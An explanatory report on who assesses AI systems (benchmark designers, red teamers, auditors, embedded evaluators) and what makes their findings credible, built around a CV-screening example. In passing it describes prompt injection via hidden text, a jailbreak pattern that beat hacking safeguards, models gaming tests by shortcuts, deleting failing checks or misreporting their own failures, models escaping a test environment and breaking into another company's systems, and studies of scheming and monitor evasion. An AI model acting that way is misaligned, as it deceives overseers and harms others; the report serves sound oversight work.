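# Who checks claims about AI systems: benchmark designers, red-teaming providers and auditors

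## The people who test AI systems and what makes their word credible

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems claim that their systems are accurate, safe, fair or hard to trick. Checking such claims is called AI assessment. Some assessors work for the company whose system they check, some sell assessment as a service, and others are academics, journalists, nonprofits or public agencies working without the company's invitation. Assessors use different methods and have different levels of access to the system, so two products labeled "independently tested" can deserve quite different amounts of trust.

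Suppose a vendor builds and sells software that scores job applicants' CVs, and tells employers it is "unbiased and robust". The vendor is the developer, and an employer that screens applicants with the software is the deployer. An employer who wants to check the claim could turn to several kinds of assessor, and each would provide a different kind of evidence.

### What each assessor could contribute

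A benchmark designer would build a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example 2,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have already graded, including some pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. Every vendor's tool can then be tested on the same CVs, and the employer can compare the scores. But the scores only measure performance on those CVs, so an employer who hires nurses would learn little if the CVs came from software engineers.

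A red-teaming provider would test the claim that a system is "robust". Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave, to find weaknesses before someone else does. To test a CV screener, the team might hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page, paste the whole job advert into a CV, or submit one CV in two file formats to see whether the score changes. The employer gets a list of failures, which may be short because the tool is robust or because the team had only a week to test it.

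Internal auditors work for the vendor, so they can see the training data, the code, the abandoned versions and the complaints. They can also catch a bad product before it is used on applicants. In 2018, Amazon made headlines for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) treats this case as an exception, because companies rarely publish their internal auditors' findings.

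An external auditor would check the tool against the vendor's written claim, a standard, or a law such as New York City's bias-audit rule for hiring tools, and report a conclusion that employers and applicants can use. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that internal audits invite conflicts of interest, but third-party auditors may not get the critical data.

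A risk consultant asks, more broadly, what happens to the client if the claim turns out to be false. This includes contract terms, legal exposure, who reconsiders rejected applicants, and how to monitor the tool after purchase. A consultant may do all of this without testing the model. Some firms also test systems. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, names the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen among the many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients.

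### First, second and third party

People in the field usually sort assessments by the assessor's tie to the company. In a first-party assessment, the company checks itself, as when the vendor's own fairness team tests the CV tool. In a second-party assessment, the assessor is a business partner or a contractor acting for the company, such as an employer testing the tool before buying it or a consultancy paid by the vendor. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the company, such as a university lab or a regulator.

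The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts as third-party an "ostensibly independent" body engaged specifically to do the audit. Its example is Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Costanza-Chock and colleagues require that a third party have no contractual relationship with the company, which would make the Myanmar assessment second-party. Kim and colleagues ask only for people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, taken literally, would include employees in another department of the same company.

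The difference matters especially in hiring software. The screening company pymetrics had outside researchers examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, then marketed the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that many members of the conference that had accepted the paper objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The researchers may well have done good work, but a buyer who took "third-party" to mean "no ties to the vendor" would have been wrong. It is safer to treat a firm that a vendor hires to examine the vendor's own product as a second party. Raji and colleagues similarly advise looking at an audit's actual arrangements instead of its label.

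### Tests, audits and certificates

A test measures something. For example, an assessor might run 1,000 CVs through the tool twice, changing only the names, and count how often the score changes. Somebody still has to decide whether that number is good enough.

In an audit, that decision is already written down as a claim, standard or law. The auditor gathers evidence, which may include tests, and reports whether the system or organisation meets it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide this work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company. If the vendor says "we tested for sex and race bias before release", an auditor could verify that claim from the test logs in an afternoon, but would need an evaluation to find out whether the tool is biased.

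A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that an organisation or product meets a written standard. It shows only that the audit was passed, so its value depends on what the standard requires. For example, an employer can learn little from a certificate for orderly project management about how the tool scores women.

People mix up these words even when describing well-known assessors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, because people were unsure whether it was an auditor. METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. A California bill, SB 813, would define an AI auditor as someone who, on behalf of a third party, checks an AI system against state law or assesses it under a published safety standard. As of July 2026, California had not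 enacted any of the independent audit requirements that legislators had proposed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026).

### Who answers to whom

Accountability means that one party has to explain what it did, and another can question the explanation and penalize the first party if it is bad. The vendor answers to the employer, who can cancel the contract. The employer answers to regulators, who can fine it, and to applicants, who in some places can sue. An assessment supplies evidence but cannot replace these powers, because a damning report can be ignored if nobody is able to cancel, fine or sue.

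According to Brundage and colleagues, safety needs standards for what counts as safe enough, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. Audits supply the evidence. The standards and incentives have to come from elsewhere, though an audit can strengthen existing incentives, for instance when an insurer charges less for good practice. Brundage and colleagues add that there is limited value in verifying a trivial claim, such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system". A claim that a system is "unbiased and robust" is not much better until the vendor says between whom it is unbiased and against what it is robust.

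Evidence can have consequences when somebody has power over the company. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the fine that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, imposed on TikTok for improper use of children's data. It also warns of audit-washing, in which powerful interests use audits to appear accountable without being so. Both points come from *AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024), which calls audits an "aspirational accountability measure".

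The facial recognition company Clearview AI used a favourable test result to advertise itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that even if the claim were true, it would not answer the legal actions over how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more broadly, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

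### Six conditions of credibility

How far should an employer believe a finding about the CV tool? It depends on six things.

- Competence: the assessor understands both the technology and the setting. Here that means machine learning and also hiring, including employment law.
- Independence: the vendor cannot reward a good finding or punish a bad one, whether through fees, future work, jobs or personal ties.
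- Access: the assessor sees enough to check the claim. Scores may suffice to show that the tool treats two groups differently, while finding out why may take the training data or the code.
- Sound method: the test measures what the claim is about, and another competent person could repeat it and get a similar answer.
- Disclosure: readers can find out what the assessor did, what came of it, and what the assessor could not see or may not say.
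- Consequences: when the finding is bad, somebody has both the duty and the power to act on it, by repairing the tool, withdrawing it or penalising the vendor.

Most of these appear in earlier lists. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection, transport and healthcare, and looked at scope, independence, the auditor's access and legal protection, professional standards, and what has to happen after the audit. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies for independence, relevant expertise from several organisations, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged staff. The letter's five conditions include no duty on the company to act on a bad finding. That is a real gap, since an assessor could enjoy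 all five and change nothing. (The signatories do say that their list is not comprehensive, and that such evaluations should complement other oversight.)

An assessment can meet several of these conditions and still fail on one, such as method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public agency with plenty of technical expertise, regularly tested commercial face recognition systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore did not find until 2019 that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

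Developers can also restrict what assessors disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR had high access and could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that this had happened and whether its findings relied on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check that evidence themselves.

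Independence is harder to define than a rule about money suggests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and METR says that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Critics still object to the personal and career ties between METR's staff and those companies, Curi reports. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do. Both sides have a point, because the people most competent to assess a new technology will often have worked for the companies that make it.

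### The field in 2022 and since

The field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues shows how the conditions worked in practice as of 2022. They catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work, interviewed 10 leaders in the field, and then surveyed contacts at all 189 organisations, receiving 152 replies. Only 56 respondents had personally taken part in an audit, and many of the figures on practice are based on answers from 43 to 46 people. Most respondents were in the United States.

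Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and the rest mostly built their own. "There are literally no standards", the head of internal audit at a social media company told the interviewers. While 77% of auditors assessed accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, fewer than 40% examined how a system holds up against people trying to abuse it. An employer who bought a typical audit of the CV tool in 2022 would probably have learned something about the vendor's claim that it was "unbiased", but nothing about the claim that it was "robust".

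Auditors did worse on disclosure. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results, though 82% of all respondents thought the law should require at least some disclosure. Several auditors blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit consultancy ORCAA, said she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her. Some auditors may also have withheld links because the survey was anonymous and a link would identify them. Every auditor whom more than one respondent named as "best in class" had published at least one audit.

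No first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical detail they needed, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. These percentages are rough because the second- and third-party groups had at most 16 and 11 members, but the difference is in the expected direction. Of 43 auditors, 28 said they lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that nobody carried out.

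By late 2026, developers were bringing in outside assessors. Anthropic had given a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI had announced embedded assessors from four organisations, but researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of the company's promises. California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

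## Stating the claim and choosing who should check it

Nobody can test a vendor's claim that its CV-screening tool is "unbiased and robust" until the vendor says what result would disprove it. If women scored lower in a trial, the vendor could reply that the CVs were unusual, that the employer had changed the settings, or that the gap was too small to matter. So before paying anyone to test the tool, the employer should get the vendor to put a narrower claim in writing.

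Large AI developers have the same problem with the word "safe". When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built, as the company explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

### Turning "unbiased" and "robust" into testable claims

Suppose a hospital wants to use the tool to shortlist nurses. Its two claims might look like this, though the figures are invented and a real hospital would have to choose its own.

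| | "Unbiased" | "Robust" |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.2, with the hospital's own settings | Version 4.2, with the hospital's own settings and the vendor's filter for hidden text switched on |
| People or tasks covered | Women and men applying for nursing posts | Nursing applicants who want a higher score and can change only their own CV |
| Conditions of use | English CVs in PDF or Word; a recruiter reads every CV that scores 70 or more | The same, with two weeks for testers who can look up tricks online but cannot see the code |
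| Measure | Submit 1,000 CVs twice, under a woman's and a man's name. Count the pairs in which only the woman's version reaches 70, and those in which only the man's does | Apply each trick to 300 CVs that scored below 70, and count how many then reach 70 |
| Threshold | The two counts differ by 10 at most | No trick works on more than 3 of the 300 |
| Evidence that would refute the claim | A difference of more than 10, in a test that another team can repeat | One repeatable trick that works on 4 or more |

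Vendors update their products, so a result for version 4.2 may not hold for version 4.3. In systems built on language models, results also depend on the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let a model carry out a task. OpenAI calls these the harness, and in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) it asks evaluators to describe the harness, the safeguards and the budget as well as the model. One example in the playbook is a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of models' hacking skills on simulated computer networks. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget.

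Whether a tool counts as unbiased can depend on the measure. Swapping the names on CVs will reveal a tool that reacts to names, but not one that marks down career breaks. If more women than men have taken such breaks, the second tool would treat both versions of every CV alike and still reject women more often. To detect that, the hospital would have to compare the selection rates of real applicants, for example with the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group). The vendor should say which of these measures it means by "unbiased", or commit to both.

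The measure in the table is a difference between two counts because some tools score the same CV differently from one run to the next. Chance will then split some pairs, but about equally in both directions. A very erratic tool could still exceed 10 by chance, so the test is worth running twice. Small samples also limit the "robust" claim, since a trick that failed on all 300 CVs could still work on as many as one CV in 100. The claim covers only deliberate manipulation. Whether a CV gets the same score in PDF and in Word is a separate claim that needs its own test.

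Developers often publish results without saying what score would be good enough. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. On ambiguous questions, the larger model got 87% right and OpenAI's o4-mini got 82%. On questions that contained enough information to answer, they got 90% and 95%. OpenAI concludes that the models perform about equally. The comparison seems reasonable, but it doesn't show whether either model is fair enough, or whether either is fair to nurses in particular.

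### What an outside assessor can add

Once the claim is clear, the next step is to decide what to ask an outsider to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, lists three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. This can mean rerunning the tests (replication), examining whether they measure the right thing (methodology review), or following the argument from the evidence to the conclusion (holistic review). The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that all three have limits. Replication takes time and computing power, and model outputs vary from run to run. Methodology reviewers can't catch mistakes that only appear when the test runs. Holistic reviewers work from documents that describe how a safeguard should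 behave, which may differ from how it behaves under stress.

METR (2025) did something close to a holistic review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". METR read the unredacted risk report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing a safety claim by methods other than the developer's, including attacks on the safeguards. The word does not refer here to how hard a product is to trick. An assessor who designs a new bias test instead of using the vendor's is testing robustness in this sense.

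Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as biologists who can write questions about laboratory work. The Forum says its purpose is more to design specialised tests or add capacity than to evaluate safety claims. A buyer should therefore not count supplementation as an independent check, even if the vendor advertises that it "worked with outside experts".

The Forum's description of what its member companies do or are considering is not a standard, and it leaves them to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. A buyer can still usefully apply its categories by asking whether the outsider reran the vendor's test, criticised it, replaced it or helped to write it.

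OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment that only partly match the Forum's. In independent evaluations, which correspond to what the Forum calls robustness, outside labs apply their own methods, often to early versions of a model. For GPT-5, organisations testing biological and hacking risks tried versions with and without safety measures. Another of OpenAI's forms, methodology review, is one part of what the Forum calls confirmation.

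The remaining form is expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios it had devised, using a version trained to answer any request. The experts then scored how useful the model's guidance would be to someone like themselves and to a novice. This resembles supplementation, but it also bears directly on a claim, because OpenAI used it to stress-test its conclusions about how much the models could help novices. A trial with actual novices would be stronger evidence, since the scores are experts' judgements about what novices could do.

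### When to review a test instead of repeating it

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Before the release, the company wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" capability in biology or hacking, a level at which OpenAI's safety framework assumes a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attacker by training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then training it to do as well as possible in both fields. They assumed the attacker could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing.

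Few outsiders could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its methods. These reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled high urgency. For example, it added an uncontaminated test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

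OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations, so readers can judge them for themselves. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA, an existing troubleshooting test, from the criteria for "High" capability because it covered the real-world risk imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

The review was useful because it came while OpenAI could still change the experiment, but it had limits. METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations, calls the scope "intentionally narrow". OpenAI had issued guidelines on which recommendations counted, and it had to approve METR's account of the review. None of the reviewers retrained the model, so they could have missed an error in how OpenAI ran the training.

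SecureBio partly made up for this by testing the retrained model OpenAI had already produced. That model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that SecureBio had not retrained, but was less reliable than OpenAI's o3. This arrangement deserves more use because the developer pays for the expensive retraining once and an outsider can still measure the result.

Reviewing a test makes more sense than repeating it if outsiders lack the money or equipment to repeat it in full, and if the reviewers see enough detail early enough to improve the work. The hospital, however, can submit 1,000 pairs of CVs fairly cheaply, so it should rerun the vendor's test instead of paying someone to review it.

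### Building an assessment around claims

Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should start from the developers' safety claims and try to verify or falsify them.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this to one worry: that a model might try to subvert the methods its developer uses to align and control it, or to align and control its successors. Apollo thinks that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence if they are to continue safely:

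1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

An evaluator would need different evidence for each of the four claims: the training tasks and their rewards, the test results, the records of internal use, and trials of the monitoring. A single genuine attempt in the records would refute the claim about internal use. Confirming that claim is much harder, because records that show no attempts are weak evidence if the monitoring misses some. The claim about evaluations is the least precise of the four, since a developer and a critic could argue at length over what "strong" and "suggest" mean. To test it, they would have to agree on the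 model version, the tests and the acceptable failure rate, much as the hospital and its vendor did.

Apollo is now trying this. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months working within OpenAI on these four questions, under agreed rules of access. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the work, which should help readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or could not look. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on stress-testing the company's training against such behaviour, which gives the team useful background but also makes it less of an outsider.

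### Matching the claim to the assessor

Independent tests can verify specific claims a company makes, but AISI considers the science too young for evaluators to certify that a system is safe. It is more practical to split "safe" or "trustworthy" into different kinds of claims and give each to someone equipped to check it.

| Kind of claim | Suitable assessor | Evidence to ask for | What that assessor cannot settle |
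|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: "the tool ranks CVs as experienced recruiters do" | Benchmark designer, or a specialist evaluator for dangerous skills | Scores on relevant tasks that the model has not seen, with its settings, tools and budget | Whether better tools or a larger budget would raise the score, and how people will use the skill |
| Resistance to misuse: "applicants cannot trick the tool" | Red-teaming provider | The attacks, their success rates, and the testers' time, skill and access | Whether someone with more time or a new idea would succeed |
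| Equal treatment of groups: "women and men have the same chance" | External auditor who knows hiring and has the employer's data | Results for real applicants by group, plus tests with matched CVs | How large a gap society should accept, and whether high scorers make good nurses |
| Company practice: "our staff investigate every alarm" | Embedded evaluator, or an internal auditor whose work an outsider reviews | Logs, internal documents, staff interviews and trials on working systems | Whether the practice continues after the assessor leaves, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

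For capability claims, the assessor has to look at how the model got its score. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which measured the length of tasks the model could handle by how long they would take a human. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts in them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours.

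Testers of a misuse claim should have the same resources as the attackers the claim covers. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found one attack pattern that got past the safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They had used OpenAI's own coding tool to build software that repeated the pattern automatically throughout a conversation. A team that only typed single prompts might have missed this attack, and could have vouched only for resistance to simpler ones.

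Claims about company practice are the hardest to check from outside, because testing a finished model shows little about how its developer monitors and restricts the AI systems it uses internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two early attempts to investigate from inside a company. In March 2026, an employee of the research group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company didn't know about. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the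 analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

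## Benchmarks: what a score shows and who controls the test

Suppose the vendor tells the hospital that its CV tool scored 85% on a benchmark and that its main competitor's tool scored 82%. This invented benchmark consists of 500 nurses' CVs that experienced recruiters have marked "interview" or "reject". A tool's score is the share of CVs on which it agrees with the recruiters. The vendor's tool may have scored higher because it is better, because these 500 CVs happened to suit it, or because its developers had seen them before.

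Official advice on benchmark testing is recent. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

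### Defining what the test measures

The designer first has to decide what the score should measure. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. The hospital wants good nurses, but the test on 500 CVs measures agreement with recruiters. If those recruiters tend to reject people with career breaks, a tool that copies their habit will score well. A score of 85% could therefore support the claim that the tool decides as experienced recruiters do, but it is little evidence that the tool can identify who would be good on a ward.

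Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often designers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with a keyword search and a language model, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a disputed concept, such as "harmlessness". About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

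These percentages are rough. When a second reviewer went through 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, almost every paper had at least one weakness, even though all had passed peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for designers, and the Network's advice on definitions follows it closely. Under both, designers should give a precise definition, list what the test leaves out, and measure any components separately. For the CV tool, the components might be reading qualifications correctly, judging experience and ignoring irrelevant details. A single score of 85% could hide the fact that the tool reads qualifications perfectly but is bad at ignoring irrelevant details.

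### Choosing the tasks

The 500 CVs stand in for every CV the hospital will receive. If the designer took them all from one city's job site, few may be from nurses who trained abroad or are returning after ten years away. Researchers call this use of easily available data convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% partly.

Their example of the harm is AIME, an American mathematics competition. It bans calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which language models find hard. A better method is to list the kinds of case that matter and draw at random from each. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

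The choice of tasks can also decide which product scores highest. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A company choosing a model for programming by the overall score would have picked the weaker one at software on these benchmarks.

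Some designers choose their tasks by commercial value. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, so its results would not help a hospital much. They left out government and real estate because they expect the most advanced models to matter less there. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering.

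### Scoring, and checking the grader

Most benchmarks score answers at least partly by counting exact matches with a stored answer, as 81.3% of those in Bean and colleagues' review did. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but a poorly written scoring program might mark "invite to interview" as wrong because the stored answer is "interview".

The scoring rule should also reflect which mistakes matter. The Network gives hiring as an example: one employer may care most about missing no strong candidate, and another about keeping weak ones off the shortlist. Suppose 1,000 nurses apply and 100 of them are strong. Tool A shortlists 300 people, including 95 strong applicants. Tool B shortlists 60, including 55 strong applicants. If every correct decision counts equally, B scores 95% and A scores 79%, which is lower than the 90% a tool would score by rejecting everyone. A hospital short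 of nurses should still prefer A, because B rejects 45 strong applicants and A rejects only 5.

Exact matching doesn't work for free text. If the tool writes a reason for each decision, the benchmark also has to check whether the CV supports that reason, and designers often use another language model to do this. The Network advises evaluators to compare such a grader with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automated grading tempts people to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

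The comparison can correct the result as well as test the grader. Say the grader approves 80% of 1,000 reasons, and recruiters then recheck 100 of them at random. They find that it wrongly approved eight and wrongly rejected two. The grader was six points too generous, so a better estimate is 74%, give or take about three points because the recheck was small. (The Network suggests a more refined version of this method, called prediction-powered inference.)

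Doing the recheck separately for each product is worthwhile because a grader that is equally harsh on all products distorts a comparison less than one that favours one product. In the Epoch AI study *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A vendor's model should therefore not grade that vendor's tool.

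### Keeping the answers out of the model

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test questions or answers, which inflates its score. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train on huge amounts of internet text and benchmarks are often online. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, was probably affected. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test, but note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions.

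Developers can also adapt a model to a test without training on it. If they try 50 changes and keep those that raise the benchmark score, the model will slowly come to suit that benchmark. Evaluators make a similar mistake when they adjust their instructions to the model using the same questions that produce the final score. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential errors in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for these adjustments and reserving the other 20–30% for the reported score. The reported score on a 500-question benchmark would then be based on only 100 to 150 questions.

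Some models find the answers during the test. The Network lists models that searched for answers online, found solution files left in the test environment, or deleted the checks they were failing. It recommends cutting internet access unless the task needs it and scanning the records for cheating. The NIST draft also treats internet access as a contamination risk, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. Separately, models may behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

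Designers can keep questions private, write new ones regularly, or add a canary string to the test file. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the file and leave it out of training, but it only helps if they look for it.

### Is 85% really better than 82%?

Even a well-built, uncontaminated test samples a limited number of questions. With another 500 CVs, both tools would have scored a little differently. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If each tool had faced its own random set of 500 CVs, the standard error of the difference between them would be

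√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 500) ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3 percentage points.

The 3-point gap is only 1.3 times its standard error. Two equally good tools would score at least 3 points apart about one time in five, so the hospital shouldn't pay extra for the tool that scored 85%. Each tool would need to be tested on about 1,200 CVs for a 3-point gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the evaluator had used the Network's starting point and kept only 100 to 150 CVs for the final score, the standard error would have been between 4 and 5 points.

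Usually, though, both tools are tested on the same questions, which allows a paired comparison. If the CVs are easy, they are easy for both tools, so that part of the luck cancels out. Only the CVs that one tool got right and the other got wrong show a difference in accuracy between the tools. Here are two ways the same totals, 425 and 410 correct out of 500, could arise.

| | Only the vendor's tool right | Only the competitor's tool right | Standard error of the gap | How often equally good tools would split this unevenly |
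|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools mostly agree | 20 | 5 | 1.0 point | About 1 time in 250 |
| The tools often disagree | 70 | 55 | 2.2 points | About 1 time in 5 |

In the first case the vendor's tool is almost certainly better on CVs like these, but in the second the pairing has barely helped. The hospital can't tell from the two percentages which case it is in, so it should ask for the results for each CV.

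The Network recommends several trials per question to average out the differences between runs. Repeating the test on the same 500 CVs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only those CVs. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST applied statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate what it calls generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider range of questions from which a benchmark's questions come. These methods often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current ones.

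Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In its draft, NIST asks for standard errors or confidence intervals, ExecutiveGov reports. Neither would correct for a badly chosen sample. If all the CVs in a test came from one city, the standard error would show only how much the score might vary with other CVs from that city.

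High-quality tests are expensive, so they often have few questions. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026. A harness called ProofCouncil, which runs GPT-6 Astra many times, solved nine, and Astra alone solved seven. If ProofCouncil solved the same seven as Astra plus two more, their results differed on only two problems. When two equally good systems differ on two problems, half the time one system will have solved both, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the harness is better. The price difference is much clearer, at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra.

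### High scores and real work

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index. Hong gave these two and four other models tasks that Epoch's staff do, and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six met the full standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

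*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the items on the list used to judge human employees, but a manager would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

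Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why benchmarks can make models look readier for work than they are. Designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do instead of what people can do. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. These reasons fit the results, in which the models did better on clearly defined tasks like coding than on tasks that required judgement.

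Epoch's study covers only one organisation's work and reflects that organisation's taste in charts, so another employer might rank the models differently. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Leaving it out makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but it lowers the average, so the scores understate how much of the staff's work the models can take over.

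Scores can also differ between two tests that seem to cover the same ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave the same model 68 unsolved problems, and it scored 3%. Both sets contain research-level mathematics, but the second requires the model to find new proofs on a budget of $300 per problem, and a computer checks them.

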